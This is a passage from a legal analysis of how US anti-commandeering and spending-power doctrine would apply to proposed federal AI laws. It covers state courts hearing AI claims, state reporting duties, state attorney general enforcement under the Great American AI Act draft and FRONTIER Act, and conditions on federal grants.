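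Congress also wanted electric companies to buy power from small producers, such as a factory with its own generator. Federal regulators wrote the rules, and each state commission had to carry them out. Justice Blackmun noted that a commission could do so by settling disputes between electric companies and small producers. Mississippi's commission already decided similar disputes under state law, so he thought *Testa* covered the case. The commission only had to hear the claims. Justice O'Connor, who strongly objected to the duty to consider, accepted this part of the law.

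In *Printz*, Stevens pointed out that utility commissioners are not "judges" in the sense of the Supremacy Clause. Scalia responded in a footnote on state officers who hold hearings, adding that he had "no doubt" the Court would have decided the utility case differently if it had involved the commission's work outside of hearings.

State civil rights agencies would be in much the same position as the medical board in the earlier example. If Congress banned certain hiring models and a rejected applicant complained that an employer had used one, an agency that already decides discrimination complaints would probably have to apply the ban. Its investigators would not have to search for banned models. No court has applied the utility decision to AI, but this result follows closely from Scalia's explanation of that decision.

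### Haaland v. Brackeen

Congress created the claim in *Testa*. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress can also tell state judges how to decide cases that arise under state law.

The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 applies when a state court places a Native American child in foster care or with adoptive parents. For adoptions, the judge must prefer the child's extended family, then other members of the tribe, then other Native American families, unless there is good cause not to. Texas and several would-be adoptive parents argued that this was commandeering because adoption is a matter of state law and Congress had rewritten the standards that state judges use. Before the Supreme Court ruled, the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* described the states' complaint that exempting courts from the anti-commandeering rule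 left a "loophole" in it.

The Supreme Court rejected the challenge 7–2, according to SCOTUSblog's *Haaland v. Brackeen* case page. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the argument about state courts "runs headlong into the Constitution", as quoted in *Justices Reject Tenth Amendment Challenges to ICWA* by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief defending the law. Tweedy explains that the Court held it makes no difference whether the claim comes from federal law or from state law with a federal rule added. The Court upheld other parts of the act because they applied to private parties as well as states.

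Congress therefore does not have to create a new kind of lawsuit for AI. It could leave injury suits to state law and add one federal rule, such as a presumption that a developer who broke its own safety plan was careless. State judges would have to apply it. The AI LEAD Act has a provision of this type. It would make certain contract terms unenforceable if they waive a user's rights under the act "or applicable State law", so a judge hearing an ordinary state-law suit would have to disregard the waiver.

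The Court's reasons in *Brackeen* for treating judges differently apply just as well to a law based on the Commerce Clause, though a state might reply that Congress has unusually broad power over Indian affairs and that the decision does not apply to ordinary commerce. Tweedy criticizes the Court for not relying on that power, but the omission makes the decision more useful for AI.

The act also required states to keep records of these placements and share them with the federal government. The federal appeals court had struck down the duty to keep the records and divided evenly on the duty to share them. The Supreme Court upheld both, calling them "ancillary" to the work of the courts. It relied on the same kind of early laws, about citizenship applications and ship inspections, that the justices had debated in *Printz*.

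### Which AI claims must state courts hear?

State courts could probably hear claims under the AI LEAD Act, even though the Act would let an injured person sue "in a district court of the United States" (a federal trial court) and its enforcement section does not mention state courts. *Circuit Judge Taney Opines on the Exclusive Jurisdiction of the Federal Courts* (Blackman, 2011) reproduces the Supreme Court's general rule that giving jurisdiction to one court does not by itself take it away from others.

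The U.S. Supreme Court has applied the rule to similar wording. A 1947 labor law allowed certain suits over union contracts in the federal district courts. In *Charles Dowd Box Co. v. Courtney* (1962), a company argued that labor law needed the expertise and uniformity that only federal judges could provide. The Court found no sign that Congress had adopted that view, whatever its merits as policy, so it let state courts hear the suits too. AI companies would probably make the same argument about technical expertise, and it would probably fail for the same reason.

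If state courts have jurisdiction over claims under the AI LEAD Act, *Testa* requires them to hear those claims, because they already decide cases about defective products and careless design, the bill's main subjects. The DEFIANCE Act raises the same jurisdictional question, because it builds on a 2022 law that lets people sue in federal district court over the disclosure of their intimate images. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists among the bills with a private right of action, would also allow suits in state courts unless Congress reserved its claims for federal ones. Congress could remove any doubt in the text of each bill. The wartime price law in *Testa* gave federal courts jurisdiction "concurrently with State and Territorial courts", while a bill that made federal jurisdiction "exclusive" would keep claims out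 of state courts.

Even so, state courts might not hear many of these cases, because a company that faces a federal claim in state court can usually move the case to federal court. Congress can forbid this, as it does for railroad workers' injury claims. If it wants state judges to hear many of the cases under the sample statute, it should add a similar provision.

Congress could also have federal lawyers sue in state courts. In *Fleming v. Russell* (1947), decided five weeks after *Testa*, the New York Court of Appeals held that state courts have "no discretion" to decline a suit for a federal penalty unless Congress has limited the remedy to federal courts. The US attorney general could therefore ask a state judge to fine a developer that had published no safety plan. Federal staff would investigate the company and argue the case, and the judge would decide it.

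### Where judging ends and administration begins

So far, the state judge has only had to decide a dispute. Suppose Congress wants state courts to do more and adds this sentence to the sample statute: "A state court that enters a judgment for harm caused by an AI model shall send a copy to the Commerce Department."

*Brackeen* comes close to settling whether Congress can require state courts to report their AI cases to the federal government. The Indian Child Welfare Act tells a state court that approves an adoption to send a copy of its order to the Interior Department, and a 1798 law made state courts send summaries of citizenship applications to the secretary of state. The only real difference is that some AI cases involve no federal rule, while the adoption courts were applying federal standards. A court would probably uphold the duty even in those cases, since it concerns a case that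 the judge has just decided. A duty to find out about private settlements or to ask local hospitals about accidents with AI would be much harder to defend, because that is collecting information for the government and has little to do with any judgment.

Congress might instead require the judge to appoint a monitor. For example, if a patient won a suit against a developer that skipped the tests in its safety plan, the statute would require the judge to name an expert, paid by the company, to check for two years that the company runs the tests and to report to the court.

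The closest precedent for requiring state judges to appoint an AI monitor is the 1790 law on unsafe ships, which required the judge to appoint three people who knew about ships to examine the vessel and report. In *Printz*, Scalia compared them to modern expert witnesses. Unlike them, an AI monitor would start work after the decision, but courts often appoint someone to make sure the losing side obeys an order. The requirement is probably valid where state judges already have that power.

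Congress's power to impose the monitor is less certain in a state whose judges have never used one. In *Jinks v. Richland County* (2003), the Supreme Court let Congress extend the deadline for some state-law claims but declined to say that Congress has unlimited power over procedure in state courts. The clause would also be weaker if the monitor reported to the Commerce Department or checked the company's compliance with every federal AI rule. The judge would then be supervising a company for a federal agency long after the patient's case was over.

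The last version reads, "Each state trial court shall audit the AI models in use in its county once a year." It involves no lawsuit, so the judge has no claim to accept or reject. The judge would instead have to choose which businesses to inspect, hire people to test their models and decide how thorough to be. The Brady Act left those kinds of choices to sheriffs, and assigning them to a judge does not make them judicial. The clause would almost certainly fail, although the Supreme Court has not yet struck down a duty on a state court for this reason.

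Congress could still try to turn the audit into a case by forbidding a developer to release a model until a state judge has approved its safety plan. The company would file an application, present evidence and receive a ruling, much as immigrants once did when they applied to state courts for citizenship. Scalia called deciding those applications a "quintessentially adjudicative" task even though there was often no opposing party, so the lack of one would not prevent the safety review from being adjudicative.

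But Justice Scalia also thought that the citizenship laws may have applied only in states that had authorized their courts to handle naturalization. And *Testa* requires a state court to hear a federal claim only if it already has jurisdiction over claims of that type. State courts routinely decide whether a product has injured someone, but they rarely decide in advance whether a company may sell one, which is usually an agency's job. A state that refused to let its judges make that decision for AI models would therefore have a good chance of winning.

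## Duties to report information and rules for states' own use of AI

Congress could also give state agencies duties that do not obviously require them to police anyone. One version of the sample statute requires agencies to tell federal officials what they know about accidents involving AI. Another requires agencies that use AI to follow the same safety rules as private companies. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can require such reports. Since the 1980s, it has upheld federal rules for states' own conduct as long as the rules also cover private parties.

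### The question Printz left open

In *Printz*, the government defended the Brady Act by pointing to other recent laws that put duties on state officers. Justice Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that laws which "require only the provision of information to the Federal Government" did not raise the issue in the case, which was "the forced participation of the States' executive" in running a federal program. The Court would consider those laws if someone challenged them.

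In her concurrence, Justice O'Connor approved of the Court's decision not to rule on "purely ministerial reporting requirements". Her example was a law that requires state and local police to report cases of missing children to the Justice Department.

The justices understandably left that law alone, since the police already have the parents' report and can pass it on without applying a federal rule to anybody. But an exception for reports is hard to reconcile with the rest of Scalia's opinion, which covers even small tasks that leave the officer no choices, because a police clerk who sends a report to Washington is still a state employee working for a federal program.

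An exception for reporting duties would therefore have to rest on a difference between informing the federal government and administering its program. That difference can be small. Under the Brady Act, chief law enforcement officers mostly looked up records, but they were applying a federal rule to a particular buyer.

Justice Stevens wrote in his dissent that laws which "merely involve the gathering of information" raise no serious separation-of-powers concerns. He was discussing the President's control over federal law, so his remark does not settle whether such laws intrude on the states. *Brackeen* upheld record-sharing duties on state courts, but only as part of their judicial work, so the question remains open for executive agencies.

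### Reno v. Condon

In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court considered the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which generally stopped states from releasing drivers' personal information without their consent. State motor vehicle departments already collected drivers' names, addresses, photographs and Social Security numbers, and many states sold this information. Wisconsin earned about $8 million a year from it. The act also restricted what private buyers could do with data they had obtained from a state.

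South Carolina gave drivers' records to anyone who filled in a form and promised not to use them for telephone sales. The state challenged the Act, and two lower federal courts ruled in its favor. It argued that the Act forced its employees to learn complicated federal rules and apply them to every request, with penalties if the state failed to comply.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that the Act would take up state employees' time but did not think this made it commandeering. He relied on *South Carolina v. Baker* (1988), which concerned a federal law that pushed states to issue their bonds in a new form. Many legislatures had to amend their statutes and officials had to work out new procedures, which the Court had called "an inevitable consequence of regulating a state activity".

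Rehnquist reasoned that the Act regulated states "as the owners of databases", much as it regulated private data sellers, and did not require states to govern their citizens. No legislature had to pass a law, and no state official had to help enforce federal rules against private individuals. A clerk who refuses to sell a driver's address is following a rule about the state's own conduct, whereas a sheriff who checks a gun buyer is enforcing a rule about the buyer's conduct.

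*Condon* gives only limited support to a federal reporting duty. The Act mostly required states to keep information private. It did require them to disclose data for a few purposes, such as vehicle recalls, but South Carolina challenged the Act as a whole and the Court did not examine those duties separately. Rehnquist also treated drivers' data as an article of commerce because states sold it, whereas a state health department would not normally sell its file on an AI accident.

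### The dispute over immigration information

Lower courts have come closest to the reporting question in cases about 8 U.S.C. § 1373, a 1996 immigration law. Under Section 1373, state and local governments may not stop their officers from sharing information about a person's citizenship or immigration status with federal immigration authorities, but the law does not order anyone to report. Many states and cities, often called sanctuary jurisdictions, limit such sharing and other help for immigration enforcement.

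In 1999 the Second Circuit upheld the law against a challenge by New York City, reasoning that Congress could protect voluntary cooperation by local employees. The Supreme Court weakened that reasoning in *Murphy* in 2018 by treating a ban on state legislation the same as an order to legislate.

Most appeals courts have since avoided deciding whether Section 1373 is constitutional. In *United States v. California* (2019), the Ninth Circuit read the law to cover a person's immigration status but not other facts, such as a home address or the date of release from jail. California's limits on sharing those facts therefore did not conflict with it. The Ninth Circuit used the same reading in 2020 in San Francisco's dispute with the federal government over grants. That year the Second Circuit reversed a trial judge who had found Section 1373 unconstitutional, but it considered the law as a condition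 on federal money, not as a direct command.

The Third Circuit went further in *Ocean County Board of Commissioners v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2021). Two counties argued that Section 1373 and a similar provision overrode New Jersey's limits on cooperation. The court held that the two provisions could not preempt state law, because they regulate governments and *Murphy* requires a preemption provision to regulate private actors.

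The second Trump administration has relied on Section 1373 in many of its suits against states and cities. By mid-October 2026, federal trial courts had dismissed at least eleven suits over limits on cooperation. Ten of them appear in *Federal Litigation Between the U.S. Government and Sanctuary Jurisdictions*, a tracker from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (ILRC), which advocates for immigrants. Some of the eleven were mainly about other subjects, such as arrests at courthouses. The table lists six that dealt with information sharing or the broader duty to cooperate.

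| Defendant | Dismissed | Main reasoning | Status in the November tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Chicago and Cook County | July 2025 | Section 1373 regulates governments, so it cannot preempt their laws | On appeal, Seventh Circuit |
| New York State (drivers' records) | December 2025 | Section 1373 does not cover everything related to immigration status | On appeal, Second Circuit |
| Colorado and Denver | March 2026 | State help with immigration enforcement must be voluntary | On appeal, Tenth Circuit |
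| Boston | May 2026 | A win would not help the government, because state law also bars holding people for immigration agents; the city's information rules do not conflict with Section 1373 | On appeal, First Circuit |
| Minnesota and local governments | July 2026 | The government's reading of immigration law would amount to commandeering | On appeal, Eighth Circuit |
| Rochester, New York | September 2026 | Section 1373 regulates governments, so it cannot preempt their laws | No appeal listed |

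The Illinois case is the clearest test because one part of Chicago's ordinance directly restricted the sharing of immigration status. The judge therefore could not avoid the problem by reading Section 1373 narrowly, and she held that the statute could not override the ordinance.

The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal on October 29. A Justice Department lawyer argued that federal agents have to wait outside jails and make dangerous arrests in the street because local officials may not share information. Judge Rebecca Taibleson replied that Congress had "clearly stopped short of requiring" states to help, according to WTTW News' *Judges Weigh Trump Appeal After Lawsuit Seeking to Overturn, Illinois, Chicago Sanctuary* (2026). She doubted that the court should turn an ambiguous law into a mandate. The panel did not rule that day.

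Two weeks earlier, a judge had dismissed the suit against New York City. The government said it wanted only to remove obstacles to federal enforcement, not to force the city to take part. The judge thought this made little difference, because the city would still lose the power to stop its own employees from spending public resources on federal work. *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin, 2026) quotes him calling the government's theory "nothing more than a backdoor around the Tenth Amendment". Somin, a law professor who supports sanctuary policies, also reported a rare federal win around the start of September, but it depended on the Contracts Clause, which limits state laws that interfere with existing contracts.

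These rulings are strong evidence of how trial judges now read *Murphy*, but the appeals courts have not yet decided the new cases. The rulings also do not settle whether Congress can require reports. Several of the judges stressed that immigration law permits but does not require states to cooperate, so they did not have to consider a statute that plainly orders an agency to send information.

Suppose the sample statute followed Section 1373: "No state may forbid its officers to share information about AI accidents with the Commerce Department." Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, that statute could not override a state confidentiality law, because the statute regulates only governments.

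That result also creates a problem for a direct reporting duty. If Congress cannot stop a state from keeping its officers silent, it is hard to see why Congress could impose the greater burden of ordering them to speak. The government's best reply is that *Murphy* concerned federal control over state legislation, while a reporting duty requires an office only to provide facts it has. *Printz* explicitly left room for that argument, but the duty would still have to override any state law that made the facts confidential.

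### Is there an exception for information?

Schwartz (2026) notes in *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0* that the Supreme Court has never said whether the anti-commandeering rule has an "information sharing exception." He thinks it should not have one for personal data. He builds on the work of fellow law professor Bridget Fahey, who argued in 2022 that data is a form of government power. In her view, the federal government commandeers a state when it seizes the state's data, just as it does when it takes over the state's officers.

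Schwartz does not think *Condon* answers this argument. The states in that case kept their drivers' records and had to follow federal rules about releasing them. He is concerned with federal agencies that take state data and use it for a purpose the state never accepted.

He gives two recent examples. Federal health officials gave immigration authorities Medicaid patients' records that states had supplied to run the program. The Agriculture Department threatened to withhold food-stamp money from states that refused to hand over recipients' personal details. Twenty states sued over the Medicaid records and 22 over the food-stamp data, and both groups won preliminary injunctions. In the Medicaid case, the judge still let the health department share basic biographical, contact and location information.

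These cases do not show that courts have accepted Schwartz's theory. In the Medicaid case, the judge first objected that the agency had acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Much of Schwartz's criticism also concerns agencies that broke earlier agreements or acted without authority from Congress. A reporting duty that Congress wrote openly into an AI statute would not have those faults. Privacy would also matter less if the reports left out people's names.

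His argument is stronger where a state has spent money to create the information. *Printz* protects a state's control over its employees' work, and an investigation file is the product of that work. If Congress could demand every file as soon as a state finished it, the federal government would get much of the benefit of commandeering the investigators without ordering them to investigate.

### Three kinds of AI reporting duty

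The least risky version would cover only accidents that an agency already knows about: "A state agency that receives a report of a death or serious injury involving an AI system shall send a copy to the Commerce Department within 30 days." This closely resembles the missing-children law. The agency would not have to investigate anything or tell a company what to do. A court would probably uphold it, but there is considerable doubt because the Supreme Court has not ruled on the subject.

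The clause would be weaker if it required agencies to report every injury "caused by" an AI system, because an agency that had to investigate the cause would be doing more than passing on information. A police department usually knows when a driverless car has hit a pedestrian, but a benefits office may not know whether a family lost its payments because of a faulty model, a typing error or a correct decision.

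A duty to hand over audit files would be riskier. Suppose Congress required any state agency that audits an AI developer to send the complete file to the Commerce Department. This would add little work because the file already exists, but the file may contain analysis by the state's lawyers and trade secrets that the developer supplied under a promise of confidentiality. Developers might be less open with state auditors if they knew a federal agency would receive everything. Some states might do fewer audits to avoid having to send files.

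Reason's *Federal Court Strikes Down Immigration-Related Subpoenas of Minnesota Officials on Anti-Commandeering Grounds* reports that a federal court recently rejected the subpoenas on those grounds because it found they were part of an effort to coerce the state and its local governments into dropping their sanctuary policies. The ruling is a limited precedent for AI because it relied on that finding. A subpoena for one file in a genuine federal case against one developer would be much easier to defend than a permanent order to surrender every file, which a court could uphold or strike down.

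The riskiest reporting duty would make the state gather new information: "Each state attorney general shall collect a list of incidents from every large developer each quarter and send it to the Commerce Department." A court would almost certainly strike this down. State lawyers would have to demand answers from private companies, pursue late responders, and decide whether each list was complete. *Condon* upheld the drivers' data law partly because it did not make states regulate their own citizens in this way. Calling the job "reporting" would not help, since the sheriffs in *Printz* also had to collect information.

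Congress can do this last job without the states by ordering developers to send their lists directly to a federal agency. State agencies are more useful for accidents that developers never hear about, such as those recorded by coroners, public hospitals and the police. To avoid risking a lawsuit, Congress could ask for those records as a condition of a grant.

### When the state is the user

Congress could require every hospital that uses AI to report accidents with its own systems, whether a company or a state owns the hospital. A state would then be reporting as a deployer of AI, under the same rule as its private competitors. Its position would differ from that of an agency that hears about an accident with someone else's system.

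The main precedent is *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), which concerned whether federal minimum-wage and overtime rules applied to a city's public transit system. In 1976 the Supreme Court had held that Congress could not impose such rules on states in areas of "traditional governmental functions". Lower courts struggled to decide which functions were traditional, protecting the licensing of drivers, for example, but not the regulation of traffic.

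Justice Blackmun, who had provided the fifth vote for the 1976 decision, changed his mind in *Garcia* and wrote the opinion overruling it, again by five votes to four. He thought judges could not draw a workable line around traditional functions, and that the states' main protection against burdensome federal laws was their influence in the national political process. The transit system therefore had to follow the wage rules like any other employer.

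*New York* and *Printz* did not overrule *Garcia*. O'Connor, who had dissented in *Garcia*, explained in *New York* that the waste law was different because it did not subject states to the same legislation as private parties. In *Murphy*, Justice Alito stated the principle more generally, writing that the anti-commandeering rule does not apply when Congress "evenhandedly regulates an activity in which both States and ...". He cited *Condon* as an example.

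*Brackeen* addressed how evenly a federal law must treat states and private parties. Under the Indian Child Welfare Act, "any party" that wants to put a Native American child in foster care, or to end the parents' rights, must first make "active efforts" to keep the family together. Texas objected that state agencies bring most of these cases, so the duty was in practice an order to the states. Justice Barrett answered that private parties bring them too. She wrote that a commandeering argument is "a heavy lift" when a law covers both on its face, and that Texas had not succeeded.

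A law can therefore be evenhanded even if states do more of the regulated activity than private parties. The Court did not specify a minimum number of private parties.

### A rule for AI hiring tools

Suppose Congress adds this clause to the sample statute: "No employer may use an AI system to rank or reject job applicants unless an independent expert has tested it for unlawful discrimination within the past year." The statute defines employers to include private companies, state agencies and local governments.

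The clause is probably valid because it treats a state university that uses a model to choose accountants the same way as a bank that does so. The Supreme Court upheld a similar rule on employment in *EEOC v. Wyoming* (1983), which applied the federal ban on age discrimination to a state that had forced a game and fish supervisor to retire at 55.

The state would have to pay for tests and might have to change its civil service laws. Under *Baker* and *Condon*, those burdens do not make the clause commandeering, because any employer that uses the tools has to comply. The state could avoid the duty by having people read the applications.

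Congress should say clearly that the clause covers states. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), the Court refused to apply the age discrimination law to Missouri's appointed judges because Congress had not made its intention plain. A judge might be similarly reluctant to read "employer" as covering a governor who uses AI to select senior officials.

The clause would be harder to enforce against a state than against a company. Under *Alden*, a rejected applicant generally could not sue the state for damages, so enforcement would fall mostly to the US attorney general. The drivers' data law upheld in *Condon* let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day from a state agency with a policy of substantial noncompliance, but the Court did not discuss the penalty separately.

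A statute that covers private employers could still have other provisions that commandeer the states. An order from Congress for state labor departments to inspect companies' test results would do so, because inspecting other employers is regulation. Wording the order neutrally, as a rule for "any person who inspects employers under state law," would not change this, because the rule would still apply only to the state and those working for it.

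### Rules for states alone

If Congress removed private employers from the hiring clause, only state agencies would have to test their tools. States could then repeat South Carolina's argument in *Condon* that Congress may regulate states only through laws that also apply to private parties. The Fourth Circuit accepted that argument in *Condon v. Reno*. The Supreme Court reversed, but Rehnquist did not say whether the argument was right, because the drivers' data law also covered private resellers.

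A state could make a good case against the narrower clause, whose testing rule applies only to state agencies. *Garcia* relies on politics to protect the states, and that protection works better when private employers face the same costs and lobby against them too. The clause also looks like the kind of law Scalia condemned in *Printz*, a law whose whole object is to direct the state's executive.

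The federal government would reply that the clause controls how the state chooses its own staff and still does not make the state govern anybody else. *Condon* treated the lack of any duty to regulate citizens as important. The reply would be stronger if another federal law already required private employers to test their tools, because a court could then consider the two laws together. Without such a law, the outcome is uncertain, and Congress could easily avoid that risk by restoring private employers to the clause.

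A rule limited to policing would be even more doubtful: "No state or local police officer may arrest a person solely because a facial recognition system has identified them." Private companies also hire people, but police use the state's own authority when they make arrests. Extending the rule to FBI agents would not make it evenhanded in *Murphy*'s sense, because Alito compared states with private actors.

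The government could argue that this rule protects people from the state rather than enlisting the police in a federal program. The argument is serious, since the sheriffs in *Printz* had to enforce a federal law and these officers would not. But Congress would be deciding how a state enforces its own criminal law, and after *Murphy* the fact that the rule is a ban would not help much. The Commerce Clause would also be a weaker basis, because arresting a suspect, unlike selling software to a police department, is not clearly commerce.

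Congress could bar companies from selling any facial recognition system that had not passed an accuracy test, whether the buyer was a shop, a landlord or a police department. That rule would bind the developer without giving orders to state officers, but it would not stop an officer from relying too heavily on an accurate system. To regulate arrests that rely on these systems, Congress would do better to use its power to protect civil rights than the Commerce Clause.

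## Voluntary state enforcement and conditions on federal money

Congress can also let states help enforce the law without requiring them to. Suppose the sample statute provides: "A state attorney general may sue a large developer that publishes no safety plan or does not follow its plan." An attorney general who never sues breaks no federal law, so Congress has not commandeered anyone.

A federal law that says state officials "may" enforce it does not compel them, so it is consistent with Justice O'Connor's holding in *New York* that state officials cannot waive the Constitution's limits on Congress. Those limits apply to federal compulsion. The officials in that case had supported a radioactive waste law that would still bind New York if the state changed its mind, whereas an attorney general who volunteers under the sample statute can stop at any time.

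Congress can also offer money to states that agree to check the plans. The Supreme Court allows this but limits the terms of the offer and how much pressure Congress can apply.

### Federal laws that state attorneys general may enforce

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) restricts what websites may collect from children under 13. The FTC writes the rules and enforces them. A state attorney general who believes a violation threatens the state's residents may also sue in federal court to stop it or obtain compensation.

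In 2019, the FTC and New York's attorney general jointly accused Google and YouTube of collecting children's data without their parents' consent. The companies paid $170 million to settle, including $34 million to New York.

Congress gave state attorneys general a similar power over health privacy in 2009. Connecticut was the first state to use it, suing the insurer Health Net in 2010 over a lost disk drive that held the records of about 446,000 people in the state. Health Net settled for $250,000. Such sums are small partly because the statute lets a state collect only $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year for repeated violations of the same requirement.

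Both laws leave the federal government substantial control. A state must normally send the responsible federal agency a copy of its complaint before filing, and the agency may join the case. While a federal case is pending, a state may not sue the same defendant over the same violation.

State law imposes a separate limit, as it did for Sheriff Printz. A federal statute can give an attorney general a right to sue, but the office gets its general powers and its budget from the state. If a legislature prohibited its attorney general from bringing federal AI cases, the word "may" in the sample statute probably would not override that ban. Otherwise Congress would be deciding how a state divides power among its own officials.

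### The Great American AI Act

The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the Great American AI Act as "cooperative federalism" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) and names COPPA and the Clean Air Act as models. COPPA is much the closer model. Under the Clean Air Act, states write their own plans for meeting federal air standards, and federal regulators step in where a state does not. The AI draft would let states receive information and sue, but would not ask them to write plans.

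The enforcement clauses appear in *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Under section 111, which covers safety frameworks and incident reports, state attorneys general "may opt in" to receive the confidential reports that developers send to CAISI, the federal testing center. Section 112 has a similar opt-in for reports from the licensed private auditors who would examine the largest companies.

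A developer that violated section 111 would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. Section 112 sets the same maximum for a large developer that, for example, hires no auditor or denies an auditor access. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in could sue for the penalty and an injunction.

Both sections then set out how the two governments would share a case:

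- Before suing, the state must send written notice and a copy of its complaint to the US attorney general and CAISI's director. If advance notice is not feasible, the state may send both when it files.
- The US attorney general may intervene, be heard on any matter in the case, and appeal.
- If the US attorney general has already sued, no state may sue the same defendant over the same violations while that case is pending.
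- If the state sued first and the US attorney general then brings a case over the same violations, the court must pause the state's case. The state may resume only if the federal case is dismissed "without a binding resolution on the merits".

The last rule goes further than COPPA, which stops a state from filing a new case but does not pause one it has already filed. If the US attorney general took over a strong state case and settled it cheaply, the developer would argue that the settlement was binding and ended the state's claim for penalties. The draft does not require the US attorney general to consult the state first.

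Neither clause orders a state to do anything. An attorney general could ignore the program, or opt in, read the reports and never sue. A summary of the whole draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists only one affirmative duty on states, in section 256. For five years, states and local workforce boards that take certain federal job-training funds would have to consider federal forecasts about AI when they update their lists of in-demand occupations. This requirement would almost certainly be valid, because states would only have to consider the forecasts and could refuse the money. The draft would also preempt some state AI laws, which is different from ordering states to act.

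The arrangement would give state offices some of the expertise they lack. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the federal government has "orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity" than the states, and doubts that Illinois could run a complex auditing program for technology companies based elsewhere. Under the draft, Illinois would not need to run one, because its attorney general would receive an audit report from a federally licensed specialist and decide whether to sue.

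Bullock also found that the draft has no clear penalty for a company that hires an auditor and opens its records but does little about the auditor's recommendations. This limits what the suits could achieve, though a state could still sue a developer for breaking the framework that the developer published.

Trahan's office hopes that having many enforcers will protect the program if federal officials neglect it. The draft only partly achieves this, because states would have to opt in under Commerce Department regulations before they could sue. If the department were slow to write those regulations, it could delay state enforcement as well as its own. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. Delay would do more harm because the draft leaves about two years for enforcement. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks,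 and both sections would expire three years after enactment.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on June 4, 2026, to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They do not appear to have introduced the full draft since. Obernolte turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The House referred that bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

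The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps, almost word for word, the opt-in, the penalties and the federal power to take over, and it adds some powers for states. Developers would have to send their redacted audit reports to every attorney general who had opted in. If a state thought too much was redacted from an auditor's assessment of one of the largest developers, it could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions, and the department would have 30 days to decide. States could also sue for a new penalty of $10,000 a day against large developers that fail to register.

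But states would lose their role in the most urgent cases. Under the June draft, an auditor who found that a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk had seven days to refer it to the US attorney general and the participating states. Under the bill, an auditor who found such a risk in one of the largest developers' models would have at most 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could order the company to stop using the model. The shorter deadline and the power to stop a model are improvements, since a lawsuit over penalties would come too late. The drawback is that only one official would decide whether to act.

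### Can Congress give this power to people the President does not control?

Even state attorneys general who volunteer to enforce federal law do not answer to the President, which was part of Justice Scalia's concern in *Printz*. A developer sued under the FRONTIER Act could raise this as a defense. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that election commissioners chosen partly by Congress could not bring civil suits to vindicate public rights, because only properly appointed officers of the United States may do so. The developer would argue that a state attorney general who sues for a federal penalty is also vindicating public rights without a federal appointment.

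The state's best answer is that it is suing on its own behalf. States have long gone to court to protect their residents, and Congress may give them a federal claim for that purpose, as it does for injured individuals. This answer is strong for COPPA, which requires a threat to the state's own residents. It is weaker for the AI clauses, which do not mention residents and let any participating state sue over any violation. The clauses also do not specify which government keeps the penalty. If the money went to the US Treasury, a state would look more like an unappointed federal prosecutor and would have less reason to pay for the case.

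Courts have considered a similar objection to the suits that private whistleblowers can bring on the federal government's behalf when a contractor cheats it. Several federal appeals courts have upheld these suits, partly because the Justice Department can take them over. The Supreme Court left the question open in 2000, and in 2024 a federal trial judge in Florida ruled that a whistleblower was acting as an improperly appointed officer.

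The federal power to intervene in a state's case and pause it therefore strengthens the constitutional case for the AI clauses, even though it weakens the states. A court would probably uphold the clauses because many federal statutes already let state attorneys general sue. Congress could make them more secure against a constitutional challenge by letting a state sue only when its residents are threatened and by letting it keep what it wins for them.

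### What Congress may ask for in return for money

Congress often makes a federal grant depend on what a state does. The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). In 1984, Congress directed the transportation secretary to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued.

The Supreme Court upheld the condition by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Rehnquist did not decide whether Congress could set a national drinking age directly. Even if it could not, he reasoned, it could encourage the states to raise theirs, as long as it met certain requirements:

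- The spending must serve the general welfare. Courts defer heavily to Congress on this.
- Congress must state the condition unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to.
- The condition must relate to the federal interest in the program being funded.
- The condition must not lead the state to violate another part of the Constitution, for example by discriminating on the basis of race.
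- The financial pressure must not be so strong that it amounts to compulsion.

Rehnquist thought the drinking age was related to highway money because young people were driving across state lines to drink, and safe travel is one of the main purposes of highway funds. O'Connor dissented because she thought Congress could set conditions on how a state builds its highways, but not on social problems only loosely connected to them. Her test would have invalidated many conditions, including some considered below, but the Court has not adopted it.

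The requirement of clear notice comes from *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities sued over its terrible conditions under a federal grant law that declared a right to treatment in the setting "least restrictive" of personal liberty. The Court held that this language did not bind the state. It compared a federal grant to a contract, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms. Congress had given the states little money under the law, and the law did not make clear that states taking the money would have to pay for expensive new treatment.

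### When an offer becomes coercive

The Court first struck down a spending condition as coercive in *National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) v. Sebelius* (2012). Medicaid, which the federal and state governments fund jointly, pays for health care for people with low incomes. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including money for people the program already covered.

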